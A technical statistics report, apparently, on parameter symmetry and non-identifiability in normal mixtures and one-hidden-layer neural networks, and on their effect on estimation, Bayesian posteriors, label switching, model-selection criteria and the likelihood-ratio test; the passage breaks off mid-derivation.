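# Parameter symmetry and non-identifiability in normal mixtures and layered neural networks, and their effect on learning

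## When different parameters give the same distribution

A parametric statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its numerical parameters. The model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions, and non-identifiable otherwise. The simplest models are identifiable. For example, changing the mean of a normal distribution always shifts the curve. Many widely used models are non-identifiable. A normal mixture describes data as coming from several overlapping bell curves, and swapping the labels of two curves changes the parameters but not the distribution. Swapping two hidden units in a layered neural network has the same effect. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, classifies almost every model that extracts hidden structure from data as non-identifiable, including mixtures,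 neural networks, matrix factorisations and Boltzmann machines.

When several parameter settings give the same distribution, the standard large-sample results of statistics still hold almost unchanged if those settings are a few separate points. The results generally fail if the settings form a curve or a surface, because they rely on an approximation that is invalid there.

### The basic quantities

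The model has $d$ parameters, written together as $w$, and $p(x\mid w)$ is the probability density it assigns to an observation $x$. The data $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are independent draws from a true distribution $q(x)$. We assume for now that the model can represent $q$ exactly, so that $p(x\mid w_0)=q(x)$ for at least one $w_0$. The set of all such values is the true parameter set, $W_0$. Our running example is the normal distribution with unknown mean $w$ and variance 1, written $N(w,1)$.

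- The likelihood of $w$ is $\prod_i p(X_i\mid w)$, the density that the model gives to the whole sample. In the example its logarithm is $-\tfrac{n}{2}(w-\bar X)^2$ plus a constant, where $\bar X$ is the sample mean.
- The posterior is the distribution over $w$ that comes from multiplying the likelihood by a prior density $\varphi(w)$ and rescaling the product to total 1. With a flat prior the example has posterior $N(\bar X,1/n)$.
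- The Kullback-Leibler divergence $K(w)=\int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x\mid w)}\,dx$ is the average shortfall in log-density, per observation, from using $w$ instead of the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly on $W_0$. If the true mean is 0, the example has $K(w)=w^2/2$.
- The Fisher information matrix $I(w)$ is the covariance of the gradient of $\log p(x\mid w)$, and it measures how sharply data distinguish $w$ from its neighbours. In the example the gradient is $x-w$, so $I(w)=1$.
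- Identifiability holds for $N(w,1)$. It fails for $N(w^2,1)$, where $w$ and $-w$ give the same distribution.

### The mixture and the network

A normal mixture with $H$ components has the density

$$p(x\mid w)=\sum_{j=1}^{H}\pi_j\,N(x;\mu_j,\Sigma_j),\qquad \pi_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{H}\pi_j=1.$$

In a mixture of $H$ normal distributions, each observation comes from component $j$ with probability $\pi_j$, and component $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$. For one-dimensional data, the model has $3H-1$ free parameters: $H$ means, $H$ variances and $H-1$ weights, since the weights sum to 1.

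A network with one hidden layer of $H$ units, a single output and Gaussian noise on that output has the form

$$f(x,w)=a_0+\sum_{j=1}^{H}a_j\,s(b_j\cdot x+c_j),\qquad p(y\mid x,w)=N\big(y;\,f(x,w),\,1\big).$$

Here $b_j$ holds the incoming weights of unit $j$, $c_j$ is its bias, $a_j$ is its outgoing weight, and $s$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh or the rectifier $\max(0,z)$, usually written ReLU. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, study networks through this same noise model. It turns least-squares training into maximum likelihood, and it makes the divergence easy to read. If $f_0$ is the true function, then

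$$K(w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big(f(x,w)-f_0(x)\big)^2.$$

So two weight settings give the same distribution exactly when they compute the same function on the inputs that occur.

### Four results from one quadratic

Classical theory deals with what the literature calls the regular case. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) lists three conditions for it: $K$ has a unique minimiser $w_0$, the matrix of second derivatives of $K$ at $w_0$ is positive definite, and $w_0$ does not lie on the boundary of the parameter space. When the model contains the truth, that matrix of second derivatives is the Fisher information matrix. Both $K$ and its gradient vanish at $w_0$, so the leading term for a small displacement $v$ is quadratic. Plummer (2026), in *Observable Geometry of Singular Statistical Models*, writes it as

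$$K(w_0+v)\approx\tfrac12\,v^{\top}I(w_0)\,v.$$

A finite sample adds noise to this bowl. The log-likelihood at $w_0+v$, measured from its value at $w_0$, is approximately

$$\sqrt{n}\,\xi^{\top}v-\tfrac{n}{2}\,v^{\top}I(w_0)\,v,$$

where the second term is $-nK$ and $\xi$ is a random vector, close to normal, with mean zero and covariance $I(w_0)$. Setting $u=\sqrt{n}\,v$ removes $n$ altogether and leaves $\xi^{\top}u-\tfrac12u^{\top}I(w_0)u$. Four standard results follow from this one expression, according to whether one locates its peak, exponentiates it, takes its height or integrates it.

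The peak lies at $u=I(w_0)^{-1}\xi$, so the maximum likelihood estimate differs from $w_0$ by $n^{-1/2}I(w_0)^{-1}\xi$. This error is of order $n^{-1/2}$, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to a tenth. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, argues that these results follow from the quadratic shape of the log-likelihood, and that sample size matters only so far as it produces that shape. In a genetics example, the estimate still needed a correction for bias with 500 related animals or people, but not with 2,000. Focusing on the shape is useful because some log-likelihoods never become quadratic, however large $n$ is.

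Exponentiating the expression gives a Gaussian curve in $u$. The prior hardly varies over a region of width $n^{-1/2}$, so the posterior becomes Gaussian too, with covariance $I(w_0)^{-1}/n$. This is the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. According to *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019), Laplace had the intuition, Bernstein (1911) and von Mises (1931) gave explicit formulations, and Doob published the first rigorous proof in 1949. The theorem also holds when the model does not contain the true distribution, in which case the posterior settles around the parameter that minimises $K$.

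The height of the peak is $\tfrac12\xi^{\top}I(w_0)^{-1}\xi$. Twice this height is the limit of the likelihood-ratio statistic for testing whether $w=w_0$. It is a sum of $d$ squared independent standard normal variables, so it has a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. If the hypothesis fixes only $r$ of the parameters, the limit has $r$ degrees of freedom. *Hypothesis testing near singularities and boundaries* (2018) warns that users commonly assume this limit without checking its conditions. The limit can fail when the true parameter is on a boundary. For example, if the mean in $N(w,1)$ cannot be negative and is in fact 0, half of all samples have a negative average. For those samples, the best allowed estimate is 0 and the statistic is exactly 0. The limiting distribution therefore puts probability one half on zero and is otherwise chi-squared with one degree of freedom.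 A mixture component with weight zero also puts the parameter on a boundary.

Integrating the expression gives the marginal likelihood, the likelihood averaged over the prior. Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

$$F_n=-\log\int\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(X_i\mid w)\,\varphi(w)\,dw\;\approx\;-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(X_i\mid\hat w)+\frac d2\log n,$$

with $\hat w$ the maximum likelihood estimate. The right-hand side is the Bayesian information criterion, which goes back to Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*; Schwarz noted that the leading terms do not depend on the prior. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the penalty as a volume. The posterior occupies a ball of radius about $n^{-1/2}$, the prior probability of that ball is of order $n^{-d/2}$, and minus the logarithm of this is $\tfrac d2\log n$. A one-dimensional mixture of two components has $d=5$, so with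 $n=1000$ the penalty comes to about 17.

### One point, two points, a curve

Three toy models show what happens to the bowl when parameters cease to be unique.

For the model $N(w,1)$ with true mean 0, the divergence is $w^2/2$. Its only minimum is at $w=0$, the one true parameter. All four results hold in this case.

The model $N(w^2,1)$ depends on $w$ only through its square. If the true mean is 1, the divergence is $K(w)=\tfrac12(w^2-1)^2$, which is zero at $w=1$ and $w=-1$. The transformation $w\to-w$ is a parameter symmetry, meaning that it changes the parameter but not the distribution. The Fisher information is $4w^2$, which equals 4 at both zeros. The divergence is therefore quadratic near each one, approximately $2(w-1)^2$ near $w=1$ and $2(w+1)^2$ near $w=-1$.

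This symmetry does little damage. With a symmetric prior, the posterior consists of two equal Gaussian bumps, each with standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt n)$. The posterior mean of $w$ is 0, which describes the data badly, but predictions are unaffected because both bumps give the same ones. The likelihood-ratio statistic for the hypothesis that $w^2=1$ keeps its chi-squared limit because the two peaks have equal height. The integral in the free energy is twice what a single bump would give, so $F_n$ drops by $\log 2$, about 0.7, and this correction does not grow with $n$. Restricting $w$ to positive values and doubling the prior density there removes the correction. A mixture of $H$ distinct components behaves the same way, with $H!$ copies instead of two. The practical nuisance is label switching, in which a sampler moves between the copies.

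If the true mean in the same toy model is 0, the two copies merge at $w=0$, and $K(w)=w^4/2$. There is now a single true parameter, but $K$ has no quadratic term there, so the Fisher information is zero. Since $nK$ stays small as long as $|w|$ is below about $n^{-1/4}$, the estimation error is of that order. With ten thousand observations, the error is roughly 0.1, compared with 0.01 in the regular case.

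Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, showed that under weak regularity conditions a parameter is locally identifiable, meaning that no equivalent value lies close by, exactly when the information matrix is invertible. *Identification in Parametric Models: The Minimum Hellinger Distance Criterion* (2022) uses this example, $N(w^2,1)$, to show that the equivalence requires the rank of the matrix to be constant near the parameter. At $w=0$ the rank falls from one to zero. An invertible matrix still guarantees local identifiability, but a non-invertible one does not by itself prove that there is a continuum of equivalent parameters.

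For a continuum, let only a product matter. The model $N(ab,1)$ has two parameters, and multiplying $a$ by any nonzero number while dividing $b$ by it changes nothing. If the true mean is 1, the true parameter set is the hyperbola $ab=1$. If the true mean is 0, then $K=a^2b^2/2$ and the set is the two axes, which cross at the origin. The gradient of the mean with respect to $(a,b)$ is $(b,a)$, so

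$$I(a,b)=\begin{pmatrix}b^2&ab\\ab&a^2\end{pmatrix},$$

and the determinant is zero at every parameter value. Moving along the curve costs nothing at all. No quadratic bowl in two variables can describe that, and more data will not produce one.

Levine compares the loss $w^2$ with the loss $a^2b^2$, letting each parameter range from $-1$ to 1. The values of $w$ with loss at most $\varepsilon$ fill an interval of length $2\sqrt\varepsilon$. The pairs $(a,b)$ with loss at most $\varepsilon$ fill an area of order $\sqrt\varepsilon\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$, whereas an ordinary two-parameter bowl, $a^2+b^2$, would give an area proportional to $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the region around the axes has area 0.22, about 700 times the bowl's 0.0003. Because the BIC penalty is minus the logarithm of such a volume, $\tfrac d2\log n$ is too large here. The learning coefficient, from the theory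 Watanabe began in 1999, replaces $d/2$.

The toy model becomes regular if we set $c=ab$ and write it as $N(c,1)$. The original parametrization still affects a Bayesian analysis, because a uniform prior on $a$ and $b$ becomes a prior on $c$ that grows without limit near zero. This reparametrization does not work for networks in general. A single hidden unit, $f(x)=a\tanh(bx)$, is an example. If the true function is $\tanh(x)$, the only true parameters are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, each with an invertible Fisher matrix. If the true function is zero, the true parameter set is again the two axes. No single parameter can replace the pair, because away from the axes the function depends on both $a$ and $b$, not just on their product.

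### What "singular" covers

Published definitions of regular and singular models obscure this contrast. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) defines a model as regular if the map from parameters to distributions is one-to-one and the Fisher matrix is always positive definite, and as singular otherwise. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) uses essentially the same definition. Read strictly, it makes every normal mixture with two or more components singular, simply because renaming the components leaves the distribution unchanged.

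Other papers distinguish unidentifiable parameters from singular ones. *The Cramér-Rao inequality on singular statistical models I* (2017) calls a parameter unidentifiable if another parameter gives the same distribution, and singular if its Fisher matrix is degenerate. In $N(w^2,1)$, $w=1$ is unidentifiable but not singular, while $w=0$ is singular but identifiable. *Asymptotic Accuracy of Bayes Estimation for Latent Variables with Redundancy* (Yamazaki, 2012) treats a mixture with the same number of components, $H$, as the true distribution as regular. Such a mixture has $H!$ true parameters, but they are isolated and the Fisher matrix is positive definite at each.

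From here on, "regular" and "singular" have Yamazaki's meanings, which are more helpful for understanding learning. In the regular case, the true parameters are isolated points, however many there are, and the Fisher matrix is invertible at each of them. In the singular case, the Fisher matrix is not invertible at the true parameters, which usually form a continuum.

On this reading, whether a model is regular or singular often depends on the true distribution. A mixture becomes singular when it has a surplus component, one more than the true distribution needs. That component can have weight zero and any mean, or it can coincide with another component and share the weight in any proportion. The tanh unit above becomes singular when the true function needs no unit. ReLU networks are singular even without a surplus unit, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive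 factor and dividing its outgoing weight by the same factor leaves the function unchanged, as in the $ab$ toy. Murfet and colleagues note that the Fisher matrix of these networks is degenerate at every nontrivial weight setting. The rest of this report distinguishes between finitely many copies and a continuum, beginning with the copies that relabelling creates in a normal mixture.

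## From 1961: swapping the components of a normal mixture

Relabelling the components of a mixture leaves its density unchanged, and the mathematical question is whether any other change of parameters does too. Teicher's *Identifiability of Mixtures* (1961) ruled this out for mixtures of one-parameter families that are closed under addition, such as the Poisson family, and his *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures* (1963) ruled it out for finite mixtures of normal distributions. The result for normal distributions does not extend to all infinite mixtures. If the mean of $N(\mu,1)$ is itself random with distribution $N(0,1)$, the observations follow $N(0,2)$, so a single normal distribution is also an infinite mixture of others.

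Relabelling rules out strict identifiability, so writers on mixtures use a weaker definition. Redner and Walker (1984), in *Mixture Densities, Maximum Likelihood and the EM Algorithm*, first exclude parameter settings in which two components with positive weight coincide. They then call a family of mixtures identifiable if any two settings with the same density differ only by a permutation of the components. "Identifiability up to relabelling" is a clearer name for this property.

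### Linear independence

Yakowitz and Spragins showed in 1968 that finite mixtures from any family of distributions are identifiable up to relabelling exactly when the distributions in the family are linearly independent. This means that no distribution in the family is a weighted sum of finitely many others, even with negative weights allowed.

Setiawaty's *A Survey on the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures* gives the short proof in full. Suppose the family is dependent, so that $\sum_i a_iF_i=0$ for some distribution functions $F_i$ and nonzero coefficients $a_i$. Moving the negative terms to the other side leaves a sum with positive coefficients on each side. Every $F_i$ tends to 1 as its argument goes to infinity, so the coefficients on each side have the same total. Dividing by that total gives two mixtures with different components but the same distribution. Conversely, if the family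 is independent, a mixture's distribution can be written as a combination of members of the family in only one way, which fixes the components and their weights.

Uniform distributions fail the test. Writing $U(a,b)$ for the uniform distribution between $a$ and $b$,

$$\tfrac12U(-2,1)+\tfrac12U(-1,2)=\tfrac23U(-2,2)+\tfrac13U(-1,1).$$

Both sides have density 1/3 between $-1$ and 1, and density 1/6 on the rest of the interval from $-2$ to 2. The two mixtures have no component in common, yet they could not be distinguished with any amount of data. Mixtures of binomial distributions are not identifiable either, according to *A Consistent Estimator for the Identification of Finite Mixtures* (Yakowitz, 1969). The families whose mixtures are identifiable include normal distributions in any dimension, Cauchy distributions, and any family of shifted copies of one fixed distribution.

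Normal densities pass because their tails shrink at different rates. For large $x$, the density with the largest variance is much larger than the others, and among densities with equal variance, the one with the largest mean is. At $x=6$, for example, the density of $N(0,1)$ is about three millionths of the density of $N(0,4)$. If some combination $\sum_i a_iN(x;\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)$ of distinct normal densities is zero for every $x$, we can divide it by the dominant density and let $x$ grow. Every other term then vanishes, so the coefficient of the dominant density must be zero. Repeating the argument on the remaining terms shows that all the coefficients are zero. Teicher made the same comparison on the Laplace transforms of the densities. In several dimensions, Yakowitz and Spragins projected the components onto a line along which they all stay distinct, which reduces the problem to one dimension.

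Single observations are enough to identify a normal mixture. Later work replaces assumptions about the shape of the components with grouped data. If all members of a group come from the same component, groups of $2m-1$ observations identify a mixture of $m$ components of any shape. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, extended this result to mixtures in which every subset of $k$ components is linearly independent.

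### Two settings, one density

Kim and Lindsay (2014), in *Empirical identifiability in finite mixture models*, work with the mixture

$$0.4\,N(-1,1)+0.6\,N(1,1).$$

Exactly two parameter settings produce it:

- $\pi_1=0.4,\ \mu_1=-1,\ \pi_2=0.6,\ \mu_2=1$;
- $\pi_1=0.6,\ \mu_1=1,\ \pi_2=0.4,\ \mu_2=-1$.

The unequal weights do not determine the order of the components, because each weight moves with its component when the two are swapped. From 500 simulated observations, Kim and Lindsay obtained a maximum likelihood estimate with weight 0.411 on the component at $-1.003$ and weight 0.588 on the component at 0.948. The estimate with these components swapped has the same likelihood.

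For $K$ distinct components with positive weights, Teicher's theorem shows that the $K!$ relabelled copies are the only settings with $K$ components that give the same density. There are 6 copies for three components, 24 for four and 3,628,800 for ten. In large samples, the likelihood has $K!$ equally high peaks, one for each copy.

The closer together the components are, the larger the sample must be before the peaks separate. In the example, Kim and Lindsay found that the 80% confidence region based on the likelihood was in two separate pieces. At high enough confidence levels such pieces join, and labels lose their meaning inside the region. Redner and Walker calculated the information matrix for two normal components with variance 1 and weights 0.3 and 0.7. When the means are one standard deviation apart, estimating every parameter with a standard error of at most 0.1 takes about a million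 observations. When they are three standard deviations apart, the figures imply that it takes about 3,000. The regular case can therefore be a poor guide to a real dataset even when the model has the right number of components.

Wald's standard proof that maximum likelihood estimates converge to the truth needs a single true parameter value. Redner (1981), in *Note on the Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate for Nonidentifiable Distributions*, removed this requirement by treating all parameters that give the true density as one point. In Redner and Walker's version, $C$ is the set of all such parameters inside a closed and bounded region. On any closed part of the region that does not touch $C$, the ratio of the highest likelihood to the likelihood at the truth tends to zero as the sample grows. The estimate must therefore approach $C$, but nothing determines which member of $C$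 it approaches. The region must exclude variances near zero, because the likelihood of a normal mixture grows without limit when one component is centred on a single observation and its variance shrinks to zero. Li and Sedransk (1988), in *Mixtures of Distributions*, applied the idea of merging equivalent parameters to Bayesian tests of a single distribution against a mixture.

### Effects on the posterior

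A Bayesian analysis usually starts from an exchangeable prior, one that does not change when the components are permuted. The likelihood does not change either, so the posterior has the same symmetry. If every component is needed to fit the data, the posterior has $K!$ equal modes. Nishihara, Minka and Tarlow (2013) point out in *Detecting Parameter Symmetries in Probabilistic Models* that more data never remove this symmetry.

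One consequence is that every component has the same marginal posterior. In the example, the posterior for $\mu_1$ has half its mass near $-1$ and half near 1, and so does the posterior for $\mu_2$. The posterior mean of each weight is exactly $1/K$ whatever the data, because the weights have equal means and sum to 1. For large samples the posterior means in the example are

$$\bar\pi_1=\bar\pi_2=\tfrac{0.4+0.6}{2}=0.5,\qquad \bar\mu_1=\bar\mu_2=\tfrac{-1+1}{2}=0.$$

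With these values, the two components are identical and the model reduces to $N(0,1)$. The true mixture has mean 0.2 and variance 1.96. Its density at $x=2$ is 0.147, compared with 0.054 for $N(0,1)$.

As in the toy model $N(w^2,1)$, predictions are no worse. The problem arises only from averaging the parameters before computing the density.

### The missing log K!

The copies also affect the marginal likelihood, which Bayesians use to choose the number of components. Chib (1995), in *Marginal likelihood from the Gibbs output*, proposed to compute it from an identity that holds at every parameter value $w^*$:

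$$\log p(X)=\log p(X\mid w^*)+\log\varphi(w^*)-\log p(w^*\mid X).$$

The first two terms on the right are easy to evaluate. For the third, one runs a Gibbs sampler, which updates the parameters in turn, and uses its output to estimate the posterior density at $w^*$, a point where the density is high. If the sampler stays near one copy, the estimate reflects only that copy, which holds just $1/K!$ of the posterior probability. The estimated density at $w^*$ is then $K!$ times too high, and the log marginal likelihood comes out too low by $\log K!$.

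Radford Neal pointed out the error in 1999. The correction is to add $\log K!$, which is 0.7 for two components, 1.8 for three and 3.2 for four. The correction grows with $K$, so omitting it biases a comparison of two components with three against the larger model by a factor of three.

Neal's correction is exact only if the copies are well separated and the sampler never leaves the one it started in. If the sampler switches occasionally, the error is between zero and $\log K!$. Berkhof, van Mechelen and Gelman (2003) proposed averaging the density estimate over all permutations of the output, which works however often the sampler switches. The average has $K!$ terms, and a co-author of a later paper on the problem remarks, in R-bloggers' *Importance sampling schemes for evidence approximation in mixture models* (2013), that this can require a lot of computation.

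### Choosing labels

A biologist who wants the average length of male fish needs to know which component is which, though this isn't necessary for prediction. The oldest solution is to impose an order, such as $\mu_1<\mu_2<\dots<\mu_K$, which keeps one copy from each set. It works in the example, where the means are well separated.

An unsuitable ordering mixes the copies up again. Consider $\tfrac12N(0,1)+\tfrac12N(0,9)$, whose components differ only in their spread. The condition $\mu_1<\mu_2$ cuts both copies in half and keeps one half of each. The first component then has standard deviation 1 in half the posterior and 3 in the other half, so the posterior mean of its standard deviation is about 2, which describes neither component. Ordering by variance avoids this problem. When each component has several parameters, there may be no simple ordering rule, and Kim and Lindsay show that none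 exists in general for multivariate components.

Stephens (2000) proposed running the sampler without constraints and choosing the labels afterwards. Each draw assigns every observation a probability of belonging to each component. The method permutes the labels of the draws until these probabilities agree as closely as possible, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It uses all the parameters at once and needs no order fixed in advance, but it cannot recover parts of the posterior that the sampler never reached.

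A third option is to report only quantities that do not depend on labels, such as the density or the probability that two observations belong to the same component. These are always well defined and are enough for prediction and clustering, but not for answering the biologist's question.

Statisticians also disagree about whether a sampler has to visit all the copies. Celeux, Hurn and Robert (2000) treated failure to do so as a failure to converge. The argument has some force, because a sampler that cannot cross between known copies may also be missing unknown modes. On the other side, every copy contains the same information, so exploring one thoroughly is enough for any estimate. Frühwirth-Schnatter (2001) offered a way to satisfy both sides by permuting the labels at random after each step. The sampler then visits every copy, but the permutations do not help it explore within a copy.

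### Folded Transport MCMC

*Folded Transport MCMC* (Hu, 2026) removes the copies before sampling starts by confining the sampler to a fundamental domain, a region that contains one representative of every set of equivalent parameters. For a mixture, this can be the region where the components are in increasing order of their first parameter. The posterior density inside the region is $K!$ times the original, so that it still integrates to 1.

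Hu explores this region with a normalising flow, an invertible neural network trained to turn Gaussian noise into approximate draws from the posterior. The sampler takes a draw from the flow, sorts its components, and accepts or rejects this proposal according to the ratio of the posterior density to the proposal density. Since sorting sends $K!$ different draws to the same point, the proposal density is a sum over all $K!$ permutations.

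The main benefit is a check on convergence. Let $h$ be the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to proposal density, and let $\operatorname{osc}(h)$ be the difference between its largest and smallest values. A known inequality gives

$$\gamma\ge\frac{2}{1+\exp(\operatorname{osc}(h))},$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how fast the sampler converges. If the flow covers one copy well and another badly, $h$ varies enormously and the bound falls almost to zero. Sampling one copy removes this source of variation. Hu estimates the bound from samples after trimming the most extreme 5% of values.

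In a two-component test in 2 to 20 dimensions, the bound stayed between 0.90 and 0.94 for the folded sampler but fell from 0.40 to 0.016 for the same kind of flow without folding. The largest gain among the artificial targets came with four components and 24 copies, where folding raised the bound from 0.0043 to 0.624, a factor of 145.

Hu also ran four procedures on 500 observations from an equal mixture of three normal distributions with means 0, 3 and 6.

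| Procedure | Acceptance rate | Estimated means | Convergence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No folding | about 0 | 1.15, 5.60, 2.07 | about 0 |
| No folding, sorted afterwards | about 0 | −0.16, 2.99, 5.99 | about 0 |
| No folding, random permutations | 0.001 | −0.11, 3.02, 5.99 | none available |
| Folding | 0.960 | −0.12, 2.95, 5.98 | 0.878 |

Hu attributes the raw estimates in the first row to the sampler being stuck in a single copy, but they look more like averages over draws with different labels. A single copy would give the sorted values of the second row in some order.

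The results are also relevant to the dispute about visiting every copy. With random permutations, the sampler moved freely among all six copies while rejecting 99.9% of its proposals, so frequent label switching is not evidence of convergence. Accurate point estimates are not evidence of it either, since sorting the output of a sampler that barely moved recovered all three means.

The factor of 145 is an improvement in the bound, not in speed. On an artificial target with three components, the folded sampler produced 0.54 effectively independent draws per step, against 0.61 without folding. The unfolded sampler was already working well, but its bound of 0.066 implied only about 0.03 such draws per step. Folding closed this gap between the bound and the sampler's actual performance.

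Hu applied the method to vibrations of a very tall building during Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018, where three natural frequencies lie close together. The unfolded sampler swapped labels in 17% of its steps, and folding eliminated the swaps. The bound rose from 0.00001 to 0.0018. It remained low because the boundary of the sorted region passes close to parameters with substantial probability. In an earlier test with a badly placed boundary, folding nearly doubled the full range of $h$, from 30.7 to 58.4.

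The method has other limits. Summing over permutations takes little compute for up to five components, but the compute needed grows quickly beyond that. The bound covers only the central part of the posterior, not its tails. The flow must also be trained on existing draws, which for the three-component posterior came from 200,000 steps of an ordinary sampler. If that sampler misses a region, the flow has no training examples from that region.

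### A criterion that avoids the posterior mean

The meaningless posterior mean also spoils a widely used criterion for comparing models, the deviance information criterion (DIC). The deviance $D(w)$ is minus twice the log-likelihood. Writing $\bar w$ for the posterior mean and $\mathbb E$ for an average over the posterior, the DIC is

$$\mathrm{DIC}=\mathbb E[D(w)]+p_{\mathrm{DIC}},\qquad p_{\mathrm{DIC}}=\mathbb E[D(w)]-D(\bar w).$$

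The penalty $p_{\mathrm{DIC}}$ should approximate the number of parameters. In the mixture $0.4\,N(-1,1)+0.6\,N(1,1)$, however, $\bar w$ gives $N(0,1)$, which fits far worse than either copy. With 500 observations, the deviance at $\bar w$ is about 174 higher than at the true parameters. If the common variance is unknown, the model has four parameters, so the penalty is about $-170$ instead of 4.

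Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh (2026), in *A Parameterization-Invariant DIC*, replace the penalty with half the posterior variance of the deviance:

$$\mathrm{DIC}_i=\mathbb E[D(w)]+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}[D(w)].$$

Equivalent parameters have the same deviance, so $\mathrm{DIC}_i$ does not depend on which copies the sampler visits. In regular models the new penalty tends to the number of parameters. The full criterion tends to the same limit as the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which estimates the error of the predictive density and is also unaffected by relabelling. WAIC requires a separate likelihood value for each independent unit of data at every draw, whereas $\mathrm{DIC}_i$ requires only the total.

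Their first simulation used factor analysis, in which reversing the signs of all the coefficients on the hidden factor changes nothing, so there are two copies, as there are when two components can be swapped. The old penalty was negative in 1,065 of 1,200 datasets, exactly those in which different runs of the sampler had settled on different signs. It averaged $-1{,}307$ for a model with 18 parameters. The new penalty averaged 19.0 and stayed between 16.6 and 21.4.

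The second simulation used growth mixtures, in which each component is a group of people with its own average trajectory over time. Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh generated data from two groups and fitted models with one to four. When the groups were well separated, $\mathrm{DIC}_i$ selected the true model over a larger one in 94–100% of datasets, and WAIC did so in 84–96%. The proof that the two criteria agree assumes a regular model, so only this simulation supports their agreement for the larger models. The old penalty still fell as low as $-166$, even after relabelling the draws by Stephens's method. It was negative only in models with more groups than the data contained. In one such fit, the surplus group merged with different true groups in different runs. Permuting the labels cannot turn one of these parameter settings into the other, so relabelling could not make the runs agree.

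## From 1985: normal mixtures with more components than the data need

Teicher's theorem covers mixtures whose components are all distinct and all have positive weight. A surplus component violates one condition or the other, and the finite set of copies becomes a continuum. The smallest example has two parameters, a weight $a$ between 0 and 1 and a mean $\mu$:

$$p(x\mid a,\mu)=(1-a)\,N(x;0,1)+a\,N(x;\mu,1).$$

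If the data come from $N(0,1)$, the model gives the true density when $a=0$, for any $\mu$, and when $\mu=0$, for any $a$. These parameter values form two lines that cross at the origin.

### The Fisher matrix on the two lines

Write $r_\mu(x)=e^{\mu x-\mu^2/2}$ for the ratio of the density of $N(\mu,1)$ to that of $N(0,1)$. At a true parameter, the derivatives of $\log p$ are

$$\frac{\partial\log p}{\partial a}=r_\mu(x)-1,\qquad \frac{\partial\log p}{\partial\mu}=a\,(x-\mu)\,r_\mu(x).$$

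On the line $a=0$ the derivative in $\mu$ is zero. On the line $\mu=0$ the derivative in $a$ is zero and the other one equals $ax$. For data from $N(0,1)$, $r_\mu(X)$ has mean 1 and variance $e^{\mu^2}-1$, so

$$I(0,\mu)=\begin{pmatrix}e^{\mu^2}-1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad I(a,0)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&a^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad I(0,0)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Away from the crossing, the data carry information about the distance from the line but not about the position along it. At the crossing, the entire Fisher information matrix is zero.

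Near the origin the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12a^2\mu^2$, the same as in the toy model $N(ab,1)$. That model became regular once we replaced $a$ and $b$ by their product. No such replacement works here, because raising $a$ from zero adds a bump at $\mu$, so the density changes differently for each $\mu$.

Larger mixtures have the same two kinds of line. If a surplus component has weight zero, the derivative with respect to its mean is zero. If the surplus component coincides with a true component, the derivatives with respect to the two means are proportional. In both cases, the Fisher matrix is not invertible. In a Bayesian analysis, the prior influences whether the surplus component ends up empty or merged with a true one.

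The lines also connect the relabelled copies. For example, suppose the true mixture has components at $A$ and $B$, and the fit has component 1 at $A$, component 2 at $B$ and component 3 empty. Component 3 can move to $A$ and take over all the weight there, which leaves component 1 empty. In the same way, component 1 can then replace component 2 at $B$, and component 2 can replace component 3 at $A$. Components 1 and 2 have then changed places without changing the density at any point along the way.

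### Hartigan's divergence

The likelihood-ratio statistic is a natural way to test whether data need a second component, but for years statisticians could only guess its distribution under a single normal. According to Shi and Drton (2024), in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*, Wolfe conjectured in 1971 that for $m$-dimensional data with a common variance the limit was chi-squared with $2m$ degrees of freedom, and Hartigan guessed in 1977 that it lay between the chi-squared distributions with $m$ and $m+1$ degrees of freedom. In 1985 Hartigan showed that the statistic grows without bound as the sample size increases if the mean of the second component is unrestricted.

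The reason becomes visible if we first hold $\mu$ fixed. For small $a$, the gain in log-likelihood over $N(0,1)$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+a(r_\mu(X_i)-1)\big)\approx a\sum_{i=1}^n(r_\mu(X_i)-1)-\frac{a^2}{2}\,n\,(e^{\mu^2}-1).$$

This is a quadratic in $a$. Twice its maximum over $a\ge0$ is $\max(S_n(\mu),0)^2$, where

$$S_n(\mu)=\frac{\sum_i(r_\mu(X_i)-1)}{\sqrt{n\,(e^{\mu^2}-1)}}$$

is approximately standard normal. With $\mu$ fixed, the statistic is therefore zero half the time and otherwise chi-squared with one degree of freedom, like the boundary example with a nonnegative mean. But $\mu$ is not fixed. On the line $a=0$ every value of $\mu$ describes the truth equally well, so the fit can use whichever one happens to suit the sample best. The statistic is the largest value of $\max(S_n(\mu),0)^2$ over all $\mu$.

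How large this maximum gets depends on how many different directions $\mu$ offers. The correlation between $S_n(\mu)$ and $S_n(\mu')$ is

$$\rho(\mu,\mu')=\frac{e^{\mu\mu'}-1}{\sqrt{(e^{\mu^2}-1)(e^{\mu'^2}-1)}},$$

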